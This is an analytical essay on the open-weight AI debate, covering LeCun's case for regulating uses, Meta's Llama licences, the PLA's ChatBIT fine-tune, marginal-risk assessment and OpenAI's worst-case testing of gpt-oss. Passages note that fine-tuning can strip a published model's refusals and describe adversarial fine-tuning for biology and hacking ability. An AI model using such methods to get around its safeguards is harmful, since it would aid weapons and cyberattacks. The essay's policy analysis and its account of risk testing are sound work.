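# The open-source argument that governments, not researchers, should control the misuse of AI

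## The argument and who makes it

People who work on AI policy disagree about who should prevent the misuse of AI. Advocates of open AI argue that researchers should publish their findings and models, and that governments should regulate what people do with them. Others put that duty on researchers and companies, who would hold back work that others could misuse. The best-known advocate of open AI is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025. Meta made the same argument for years while it gave away its Llama models. The argument became harder to defend in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted one of those models. A few days later, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published a defence of open release.

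### What it means to open a model

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, which developers call weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The file is large but manageable. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that a model with 816 billion parameters, or weights, runs on two Apple desktop computers.

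A closed model runs on the developer's machines, and users send it requests. The developer can monitor what people ask, refuse some requests, cut off a customer or change the model overnight. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, though the developer may keep the full training code and data private, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. "Open-source AI" is strictly a narrower term, for a model that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. Meta and many others, including LeCun, use it for open-weight models too. Meta's Llama licences did not meet the strict definition because they came with an acceptable use policy that forbade some uses, including military ones.

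Nobody can recall a published model. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working, even offline, and the developer does not know who has them. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the closed Claude models, told US senators in July 2023 that a model released in this way is "entirely out of your hands" (quoted in Faisal, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, 2026). His opponents do not dispute this, but they count it as a strength because no single company then controls who uses the model or how (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

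### The steps

LeCun and his allies have not set their argument out in one place as premises and a conclusion. Put together from what they said between 2023 and 2026, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology with good uses and bad ones. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, compared AI with the microprocessor and the internet before the Senate Intelligence Committee, and granted that people would use it "for good and bad ends". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, added a weighing of the two. Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, compared AI with electricity and judged that the benefits far exceed the harm.

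2. Openness makes AI safer, more competitive and more widely available. LeCun told the senators that outsiders who can test a model find its weaknesses and help to mend them, and that businesses and researchers get tools they would struggle to build themselves. In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, transcribes, he gave a political reason as well. AI assistants will soon stand between people and most of their information, and every assistant has a bias, so a democracy needs many of them, as it needs many newspapers. Most countries cannot train a good one from nothing. They can adapt an open one.

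3. Researchers can neither foresee nor police the uses. LeCun described the uses to the Senate as "some predictable and some less so". At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in June 2026 he attacked the arrogance of the idea that only a few people are capable of controlling AI, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

4. Elected governments have the authority and the means to deal with harmful uses. LeCun asked governments, "especially democracies", to agree on common standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a practical ground in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026: he expects states to find it easier to control the physical ingredients of a weapon than the spread of knowledge. (He also claims that governments, with more computing power, can keep bad actors in check.)

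5. Governments should therefore regulate uses and leave research and publication free. Ng, who credits LeCun with the same view, separates the technology, such as a large general model, from its applications, such as a chat website or a medical device built on that model. He wants good rules for applications and none that burden the technology. LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development could be counterproductive, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports.

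The claim about policing is weaker than it seems. Meta could not monitor what people did with Llama because it had published the weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor use and act on what it finds. Since the inability to police use results from open release, it is a poor argument for open release. Unforeseeable uses are a more serious difficulty, but legislators face it too. If the people who built a model cannot predict what others will do with it, a parliament is unlikely to write the right prohibitions in advance.

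The argument also lacks a premise about how much harm one misuse could do. If a single misuse of a published model could kill a very large number of people, punishing the user afterwards would come too late, and the conclusion could be false even if all four premises were true. LeCun and Ng answer this with an empirical estimate rather than a principle about who is responsible for what. In the speech that Belshaw transcribes, LeCun said that the dangers of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes are "very widely overstated". At VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal, he pointed out that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too. Ng addressed military use a year before the Reuters report. He wrote that some people in Washington wanted to slow open source down to keep it from America's adversaries. He too would hate to see it used in unjust wars, but he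 thought slowing AI down would sacrifice too much. Somebody who expects more harm from misuse, or less from slowing AI down, can accept everything else Ng says and still want some models withheld.

### How far LeCun's testimony fits

LeCun's Senate testimony is milder than the argument people now associate with him. He said that openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced" and that proprietary models also have a role. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety mitigations and standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find what harm it can do. He also praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House that summer, which included security testing before release. All of these measures apply to developers, not to the people who misuse their models.

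On one reading, this is consistent with what LeCun said later, but that reading fails for the open-weight models in dispute. His remark about proprietary models may have been about business rather than danger, and a red-teaming standard for finished products need not affect research. He also spoke that day as an officer of Meta, mostly in the first person plural. But when a company publishes weights, the research result and the product are the same file, so a test the file must pass before release is a condition on publication. Under Ng's distinction, that is a rule about technology, which Ng opposes. The standard would be compatible with LeCun's earlier view only if companies could still release models that failed the test, and then it would have very little effect.

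By 2026 LeCun had left less room for such conditions. At the UN he compared government limits on access to AI for security reasons to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century, and spoke of "medieval obscurantism". At VivaTech he condemned the United States' decision to block foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's closed models. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no". An elected government had used its authority over a dangerous technology, as the fourth premise says it may, and LeCun objected to how it used that authority. So he wants the state to act against harmful uses but not to restrict access. The appeal to democratic authority does not justify ruling out such restrictions, so the case for doing so has to rest on the benefits of openness and on the danger being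 small.

### Teller and the 1985 directive

Physicists had an older version of the dispute. In October 1949 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised the US government that the hydrogen bomb was an evil thing in any light. President Truman decided to pursue the bomb in January 1950. Two months later Edward Teller, its chief scientific champion, published an essay called "Back to the Laboratories" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that the scientist's job is to find out how the laws of nature work and how they can serve human purposes. The American people and their elected representatives, he argued, not scientists, must decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, and whether and how to use it.

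This is the clearest statement of the premise about authority, but it doesn't support the premise about openness. Teller was recruiting for a secret weapons programme in which scientists would do the research, the government would decide how to use it, and nobody would publish the design. His division of labour leaves the state free to control the results of research as well as their application.

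The closest American precedent for free publication came 35 years later, in President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It responded to fears that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for its armed forces. A National Academy of Sciences study had found in 1982 that a good deal of technology was leaking, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to it. Reagan's policy was that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, the agency funding the work was to classify it, and to consider doing so before awarding the grant.

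Advocates of open AI can take encouragement from Reagan's directive. In the middle of the Cold War, with an adversary's army in mind, the government made openness the default and took on the burden of making any exception. But the directive applies to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it defines fundamental research by contrast with proprietary research and with "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization". A model that a company trains with its own money, for its own products, fits that definition poorly. The directive also allows restrictions under existing statutes, which include export controls that require a government licence before certain technology goes abroad. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article of the time, reports that academics greeted the directive with relief until a more careful reading revealed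 a loophole. The government can also classify research before it is published. Reagan's rule leaves the decision with the state, as LeCun's argument does, but it lets the state decide what scientists may publish.

### The charge of regulatory capture

LeCun also attacks his opponents' motives. In October 2023 he accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, here by calling for safety rules that smaller or more open rivals cannot meet. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the Trump White House, has also accused Anthropic of this. As Fortune (2026) describes the accusation, the company spreads fear of AI so that the government will adopt strict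 rules that only Anthropic can easily satisfy.

On 22 November 2026 LeCun restated it on the social network X, above a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony. He wrote in the post, which Faisal quotes, that ever since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. OpenAI built GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019, when Amodei was a research executive there, and at first published only a reduced version for fear of mass-produced fake news. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), cites a test in LeCun's favour. Researchers at Cornell University rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. Holding back the full version therefore achieved very little. The scores are not evidence of anybody's motive, though, and a text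 generator from 2019 is weak evidence about what a model can do seven years later.

Amodei had not answered the new attack when Faisal wrote about it three days later, but he had addressed its substance in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had organised an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not, which drew accusations of self-interest, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He conceded that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would shield firms like his from competition, and said it would do nothing about the people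 he fears, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, as well as tighter limits on chip sales to China and on the copying of models through their outputs. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

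LeCun's charge is wrong if taken literally, because Anthropic's stated position is a testing requirement, not a ban. But a narrower version is right. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add monitoring or restrict which customers use it. The developer of an open model has to make the weights themselves safe, even against users who can retrain them, or not publish them. The same rule would therefore probably burden open developers more, and Anthropic would gain from that. Amodei says only that testing should determine how risky open models are. The signatories have commercial interests too, though neither side's interests affect how dangerous the models are. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Zuckerberg has said that giving Llama away does not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's.

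### What Meta did

Meta's own conduct has changed a good deal. According to LeCun's account in French Tech Journal, the company's leaders argued every week in 2023 over whether to open Llama 2, with LeCun and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, vehemently in favour, until Zuckerberg decided to do it. In a public letter of July 2024, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". Even then, he said on a podcast that a large enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports his statement of July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". LeCun left at the end of that year, partly, he has said, because of talk of restricting what his researchers could publish.

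In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. On 10 August Zuckerberg promised in an essay to "resume releasing some open source models soon", and the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source software licence with no list of forbidden uses, and in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026) the programmer Simon Willison welcomed it as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta also committed to opening Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

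Meta did release those weights, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's own licence sets limited commercial terms, so the model is open-weight but not strictly open source. Meta had given the model extra safety training, on the ground that open weights carry their own considerations, and released it after it met the thresholds in the company's framework for the most severe risks. Under the arrangement Zuckerberg announced in August, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. A company that works like this accepts that a developer can judge some of a model's dangers before anyone has misused it, and should hold the model back if they are too great. That position is hard to reconcile with LeCun's comparison with the printing press.

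## Chinese military researchers' use of Llama

Two publications of 1 November 2024 made Llama the standard example in this dispute. Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published Sunny Cheung's (2024) *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, a longer study that reviewed Chinese papers on adapting Meta's models for soldiers and police. Both singled out a model called ChatBIT.

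### ChatBIT

The ChatBIT paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), had six authors. Three, including the lead author, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University, both civilian institutions. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The Beijing Natural Science Foundation funded the work, and a defence journal published it. A rule that barred the PLA by name would have left four of the six authors free to download Llama.

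Zhang and colleagues were working on open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports and social media. The term is unrelated to open-source software. They thought existing language models were unfit for this work because the models hallucinate, producing fluent falsehoods. So they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records about military matters, which they had collected from the internet. They wanted a model that would answer questions about military subjects reliably enough for intelligence work. According to a passage that Pomfret and Pang quote, the team hoped later to explore "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making".

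Nobody has shown that the PLA ever used ChatBIT. The researchers did not specify whether it was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Cheung reports that the military researchers considered it ready for question answering, situational analysis and operational support, but they were judging their own work. Zoe Haver of the security company Recorded Future later searched Chinese military patents and procurement records. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) concluded that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence purposes, that the extent of its use remained unclear, and that people who build such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. She also found that Geng had continued working in this area. In December 2024, his institute applied for a patent on a fine-tuned model that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application refers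 to Llama, but also to several Chinese models.

### The test against Vicuna

To show that the fine-tuning had worked, the team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers had made from the same size of Llama. They used BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. BLEU is roughly the share of short word sequences in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the model's answer, counting single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of words (ROUGE-2) or the longest series of words in the same order (ROUGE-L). ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points higher on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, on scales that normally run to 100.

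Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. The scores are poor evidence for that, because neither measures whether an answer is true. If a model gets a date or place name wrong in an otherwise correct paragraph, the overlap hardly changes, and ChatBIT was built because of errors of that kind. Cheung gives only one example of a factual difference, and it comes from the developers' own paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work correctly and Vicuna got it wrong.

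Vicuna was also an easy model to beat. Its makers had fine-tuned it on general conversations with ChatGPT, and the Llama model underneath was not strong in Chinese, because Meta had chosen training text mainly from languages with Latin and Cyrillic alphabets (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). If the test was in Chinese, as seems likely, ChatBIT's win is unsurprising, since it had extra training in Chinese military vocabulary and Vicuna did not.

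Reuters wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung applies the figure to Vicuna, with an "allegedly", but it is wrong even for Vicuna. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), claims 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not of GPT-4, which was the judge. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions on a scale of ten, and Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. Vicuna's developers called this "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". The 90% figure is no evidence of how good ChatBIT was, because it comes from a different test, in which a different model was compared with weaker systems than GPT-4.

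### Jamming, war games and policing

The other papers drew less attention, though one is closer to combat. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in a simulation of an aircraft jamming enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the general jamming settings, and smaller programs trained by trial and error adjusted them from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised the reward score by about 25 to 31 percent. A reward score is the number of points a simulator gives for successful actions, under rules its designers write. The increase shows that the method worked in that simulator, but not how well it would work against a real radar. Researchers at NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer under US sanctions, used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in war games.

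A June 2024 paper proposed using Llama for policing. The model would summarise reports, classify incidents and help decide which incidents officers should deal with first, drawing on crime records, social media posts and surveillance transcripts. Police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, were studying such methods. In the heading for this part of his study, Cheung calls the models "deployed", which overstates what he describes there.

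### Which Llama it was

ChatBIT was almost certainly based on Meta's first LLaMA model, although the reports contradict each other and sometimes themselves. One version of the Reuters text identifies the base as the "Llama 2 13B" that Meta released in February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. Pakistan Today printed the same report with "an earlier Llama 13B", and The Japan Times with "an earlier Llama 2 13B". Cheung also writes Llama 2, but he describes a model trained on one trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and cites the paper that introduced the first model, *LLaMA* (2023). According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained the first 13-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens and its successor on two trillion, so Cheung was describing the first. The journal's abstract of the ChatBIT paper also has "LLaMA-13B",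 the name and spelling of the first model. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute, still gave the base as Llama 2 in July 2025.

(The date of the paper has a similar problem. Reuters and Haver put it in June 2024, while Cheung cites it as "March 2024. 3". The journal's record gives volume 45, issue 3, and no month, so Cheung probably took the issue number for a month. June is the better date.)

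The version matters because Meta did not release the first LLaMA to everyone. It granted access case by case to researchers who applied, which it said was "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". About a week later, somebody leaked the weights, and anyone could then find them. It is unknown whether the ChatBIT team applied for access or used a leaked copy. Either way, the most famous case against open release involves a model that Meta had tried and failed to restrict to chosen users, the kind of control that critics of open release want.

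Meta's gatekeeping failed because it sent the model weights to many approved people, any of whom could copy them. Advocates of openness could conclude that all gatekeeping is futile, but a developer that keeps the weights on its own machines takes a different and much smaller risk. Critics of openness can also make their case without ChatBIT, since the AVIC and NORINCO researchers used Llama 2, which Meta had released to the general public.

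### The ban on military use

Meta had forbidden these uses from the start. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, which came with the first model, allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out "military purposes" and surveillance, including research on surveillance. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* similarly prohibits "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta had therefore foreseen the use that Reuters reported, which counts against the first part of the premise that researchers can neither foresee nor police what others do with their work.

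Under Llama's first licence, a user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, and disputes go to the courts of San Mateo County, California. A Chinese army institute that loses its licence still has the model file, and anyone who downloaded a leaked copy may never have accepted the terms. Cheung called the restrictions "paper tigers" and said the whole approach was based on trust. He wanted stronger oversight but did not specify who should provide it or at what point.

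### Meta's replies

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This was true, but it amounted to an admission that the policy had not worked. A Meta spokesperson then said the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant because China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) gives a fuller version of the statement, which adds that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models as fast as American companies, or faster.

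It was fair to call the model "outdated", since Meta had released Llama 3.2 by November 2024. The word "single" was unfair because the same Reuters report described AVIC's work with Llama 2. The point about Chinese models is more serious, because Llama gave the PLA very little if it already had equally good domestic models.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens on which companies train such models, and wondered what the Chinese team had achieved. The comparison is misleading, because it takes trillions of tokens to train a model from scratch, and Meta had already done that. Fine-tuning the finished model takes far less data, and the ChatBIT team had plenty by the standard of two earlier projects. For *LIMA* (2023), researchers at Meta and elsewhere fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on just 1,000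 carefully chosen examples, and human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. *LIMA* concluded that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in the first, large stage of training. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting written examples for the chat version of Llama 2 at 27,540, then trained it further on human preferences.

Modifying LLaMA to make Vicuna cost far less than training LLaMA itself. Vicuna's makers used 70,000 conversations, fewer than the ChatBIT team used, and trained for one day on eight graphics processors, for about $300. According to LMSYS, the original training of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA took 135,000 processor-hours, about 700 times as many. In a direct comparison scored by GPT-4, Vicuna received 694 points and the unmodified LLaMA received 513.

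Despite this, Pineau's doubt about the result may still be justified. If a model's knowledge comes from its original training, then 100,000 dialogues from the internet probably taught ChatBIT a style of answering, some vocabulary, and little that the PLA couldn't have looked up. But this is an awkward defence for Meta, because the less the Chinese researchers added, the more of ChatBIT's ability came from Meta.

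### Reactions in Washington

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for export controls. He wrote that Congress needed the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend such controls to AI models, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party also publicly acknowledged the story. The Pentagon's spokesman was more measured, telling Reuters that open models had benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring competitors' capabilities.

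McCaul targeted the supply of models rather than their use, and he seems to have had few alternatives. The advocates argue that governments should punish harmful uses, but this user belonged to a government, which presumably approved. Chinese courts are not going to fine the Academy of Military Science for breaking Meta's licence, and American courts have no practical power over it. When a foreign army misuses a model, a state that wants to prevent this can restrict the release of models or access to hardware, or seek an international agreement. RSIS complained in 2025 that international forums on AI were paying too little attention to military uses of open models.

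William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that restrictions would work. "Can you keep them (China) out of the cookie jar?" he said to Pomfret and Pang. "No, I don't see how you can." His reason was that the best Chinese and American AI scientists work together too closely, which concerns collaboration more than the release of model weights.

*The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, an article on the legal and policy site Just Security, defends openness. It accepts that open weights involve a trade-off between control, security and innovation, but treats the use of Llama 1, "ancient by AI standards", as no threat at a time when some Chinese models ranked among the ten best in the world. It argues that closing American models would not keep them safe either, because Chinese firms can imitate a closed model by training on its outputs. It gives more weight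 to the risk that the many countries that cannot afford to train a model will build on China's if American companies stop offering open ones. This is a good reply to the ChatBIT case, but as a general argument it depends heavily on the model being old, and it would have less force against the release of a model that was ahead of anything in China.

### Llama for the American armed forces

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US defence and security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg named Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and a dozen or so other partners in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Scale AI's use is close to what the ChatBIT team intended.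 Meyer thought the announcement was probably not a reaction to Reuters, because arranging that many partnerships takes more than a couple of days.

Clegg placed responsibility for military AI with governments. He wrote that countries using AI for national security must deploy it ethically and in line with international law, and he pointed to a declaration on responsible military use that the United States and many of its allies had joined. This applies to war the advocates' view that the developer supplies the model and the state is responsible for what it does with it.

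This argument is hard to reconcile with Meta's other statements that week. If the country that deploys a model is responsible for its use, then China is responsible for ChatBIT, and Meta's ban on military use has no obvious purpose. If Meta may forbid the PLA to do what it permits Scale AI to do, then the developer is judging which armies should have its model. Strict advocates of open source reject any such judgement. Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that users should decide for themselves how to use the technology. Until November 2024 Meta had at least banned military use for everybody, but then it began choosing between governments. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, still forbids military uses, so the American exception depends on separate permission from Meta.

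Meta wrote both the ban and the exception itself, without Congress or the president. That weakens any claim that it was deferring to an elected government, which is where LeCun wants such decisions made. A stronger defence is that a licence restrains only those who respect licences, and American defence contractors are far more likely to do so than the PLA. The ban had been holding back Lockheed Martin but not the Academy of Military Science, so Meta had good reason to lift it. But in doing so Meta chose among users, and its choice made a practical difference only to the side it favoured.

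## Whether open release gives adversaries anything they lack

The case for open release depends heavily on the factual claim that withholding a model would prevent little misuse, because people who mean harm have other tools. If that is true, a developer who withholds a model deprives the public of it and makes almost nobody safer. Meta relied on this claim in November 2024 when it called the role of one old Llama model irrelevant. Testing the claim requires comparing what people can do with a published model with what they could have done without it.

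### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, such as a web search or a closed model. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia has a low marginal risk, however dangerous the facts are. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but they included Joelle Pineau of Meta, who later played down ChatBIT.

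The method has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues wrote it four months before the ChatBIT paper appeared, but a military question-answering chatbot fits it well enough:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is an army research institute with a state behind it, which wants a model to answer questions about foreign forces from public material. The harm is that its analysts work faster or miss less.

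2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Military analysts had search engines and translation software long before Llama. By the time of the ChatBIT paper they also had Chinese models. Alibaba had published a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, its own open-weight model, in September 2023.

3. Establish what defences exist already. For email scams these are spam filters and laws. Against an army that reads public sources, the main defence is to keep secrets out of them, and that works equally well whichever model the army uses.

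4. Look for evidence that open models add something which existing tools did not allow and existing defences do not stop. ChatBIT provides none. Its developers compared it with Vicuna, which is also built on Llama, so their test cannot show what Llama contributed. A useful test would give a Chinese model the same training examples and compare the two.

5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Armies already try to deceive each other's analysts, and they could plant false reports for a model to find.

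6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. It is unknown whether the PLA ever used ChatBIT, or whether the team chose Llama because it was better than the alternatives or just because it was familiar.

By this method, Llama probably gave the PLA very little in June 2024 that it didn't already have. Meta's case is weaker for March 2023, when the first LLaMA leaked, because Alibaba had not yet published any Qwen model and an army that wanted a small, capable model to retrain had fewer to choose from.

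The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had tools for that and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let people without any skill make them. They also warned that the method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and misses risks nobody has thought of. Their verdict on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024 but are much harder to defend now.

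### What the PLA uses now

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Two months later, FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's latest models for non-combat tasks. Haver, in a study for Recorded Future (2025), thought it very likely that the PLA had rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models. The study's evidence that the PLA used them for intelligence was weaker, because it came from a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model.

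Procurement records also indicate that the Chinese military is seeking tools that use Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province, which wanted a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration".

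A tender shows only what an army wants to buy, and Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products. It also could not verify a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Cheung and Lau also found doubts inside the PLA, where experts at an army academy wrote that R1 was too large for small autonomous craft and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

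Even with those doubts, this is good evidence for Meta's side. Within two years of Llama 2, the PLA was asking its suppliers for Chinese models, which it had a political reason to prefer because Beijing wants to depend less on foreign technology. Withholding the next Llama would therefore deprive the PLA of little. But the PLA does not need DeepSeek to publish its models either. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and a company that does that could also give them a closed model. Publication matters more to users without government support, such as criminals.

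### How far open models trail

An open-weight model can replace a closed one for an attacker only if it is good enough for the attack. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

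The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, a running list of results from the research group Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that closed developers have not released.

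Withholding the most capable models therefore keeps them from people for somewhere between three months and most of a year. Whether that delay is useful depends on what else is available. If five public models can already answer questions about radar, a sixth adds almost nothing, and its developer can fairly say that withholding it would be pointless. But the first public model that can break into a corporate network unaided adds that entire ability at once. Its developer can't point to existing substitutes and can say only that there will soon be some.

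AISI calls the gap "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If their developers had published the weights that month, defenders would have had no preparation time. The next jump may already have happened. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

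Advocates of openness can reply that a few months' delay also keeps good users waiting. It does, and for most abilities that is probably reason enough not to delay. The argument is weaker where a few months of repairs would prevent a good deal of harm.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so testing gpt-oss as released would have shown little about the worst case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget.

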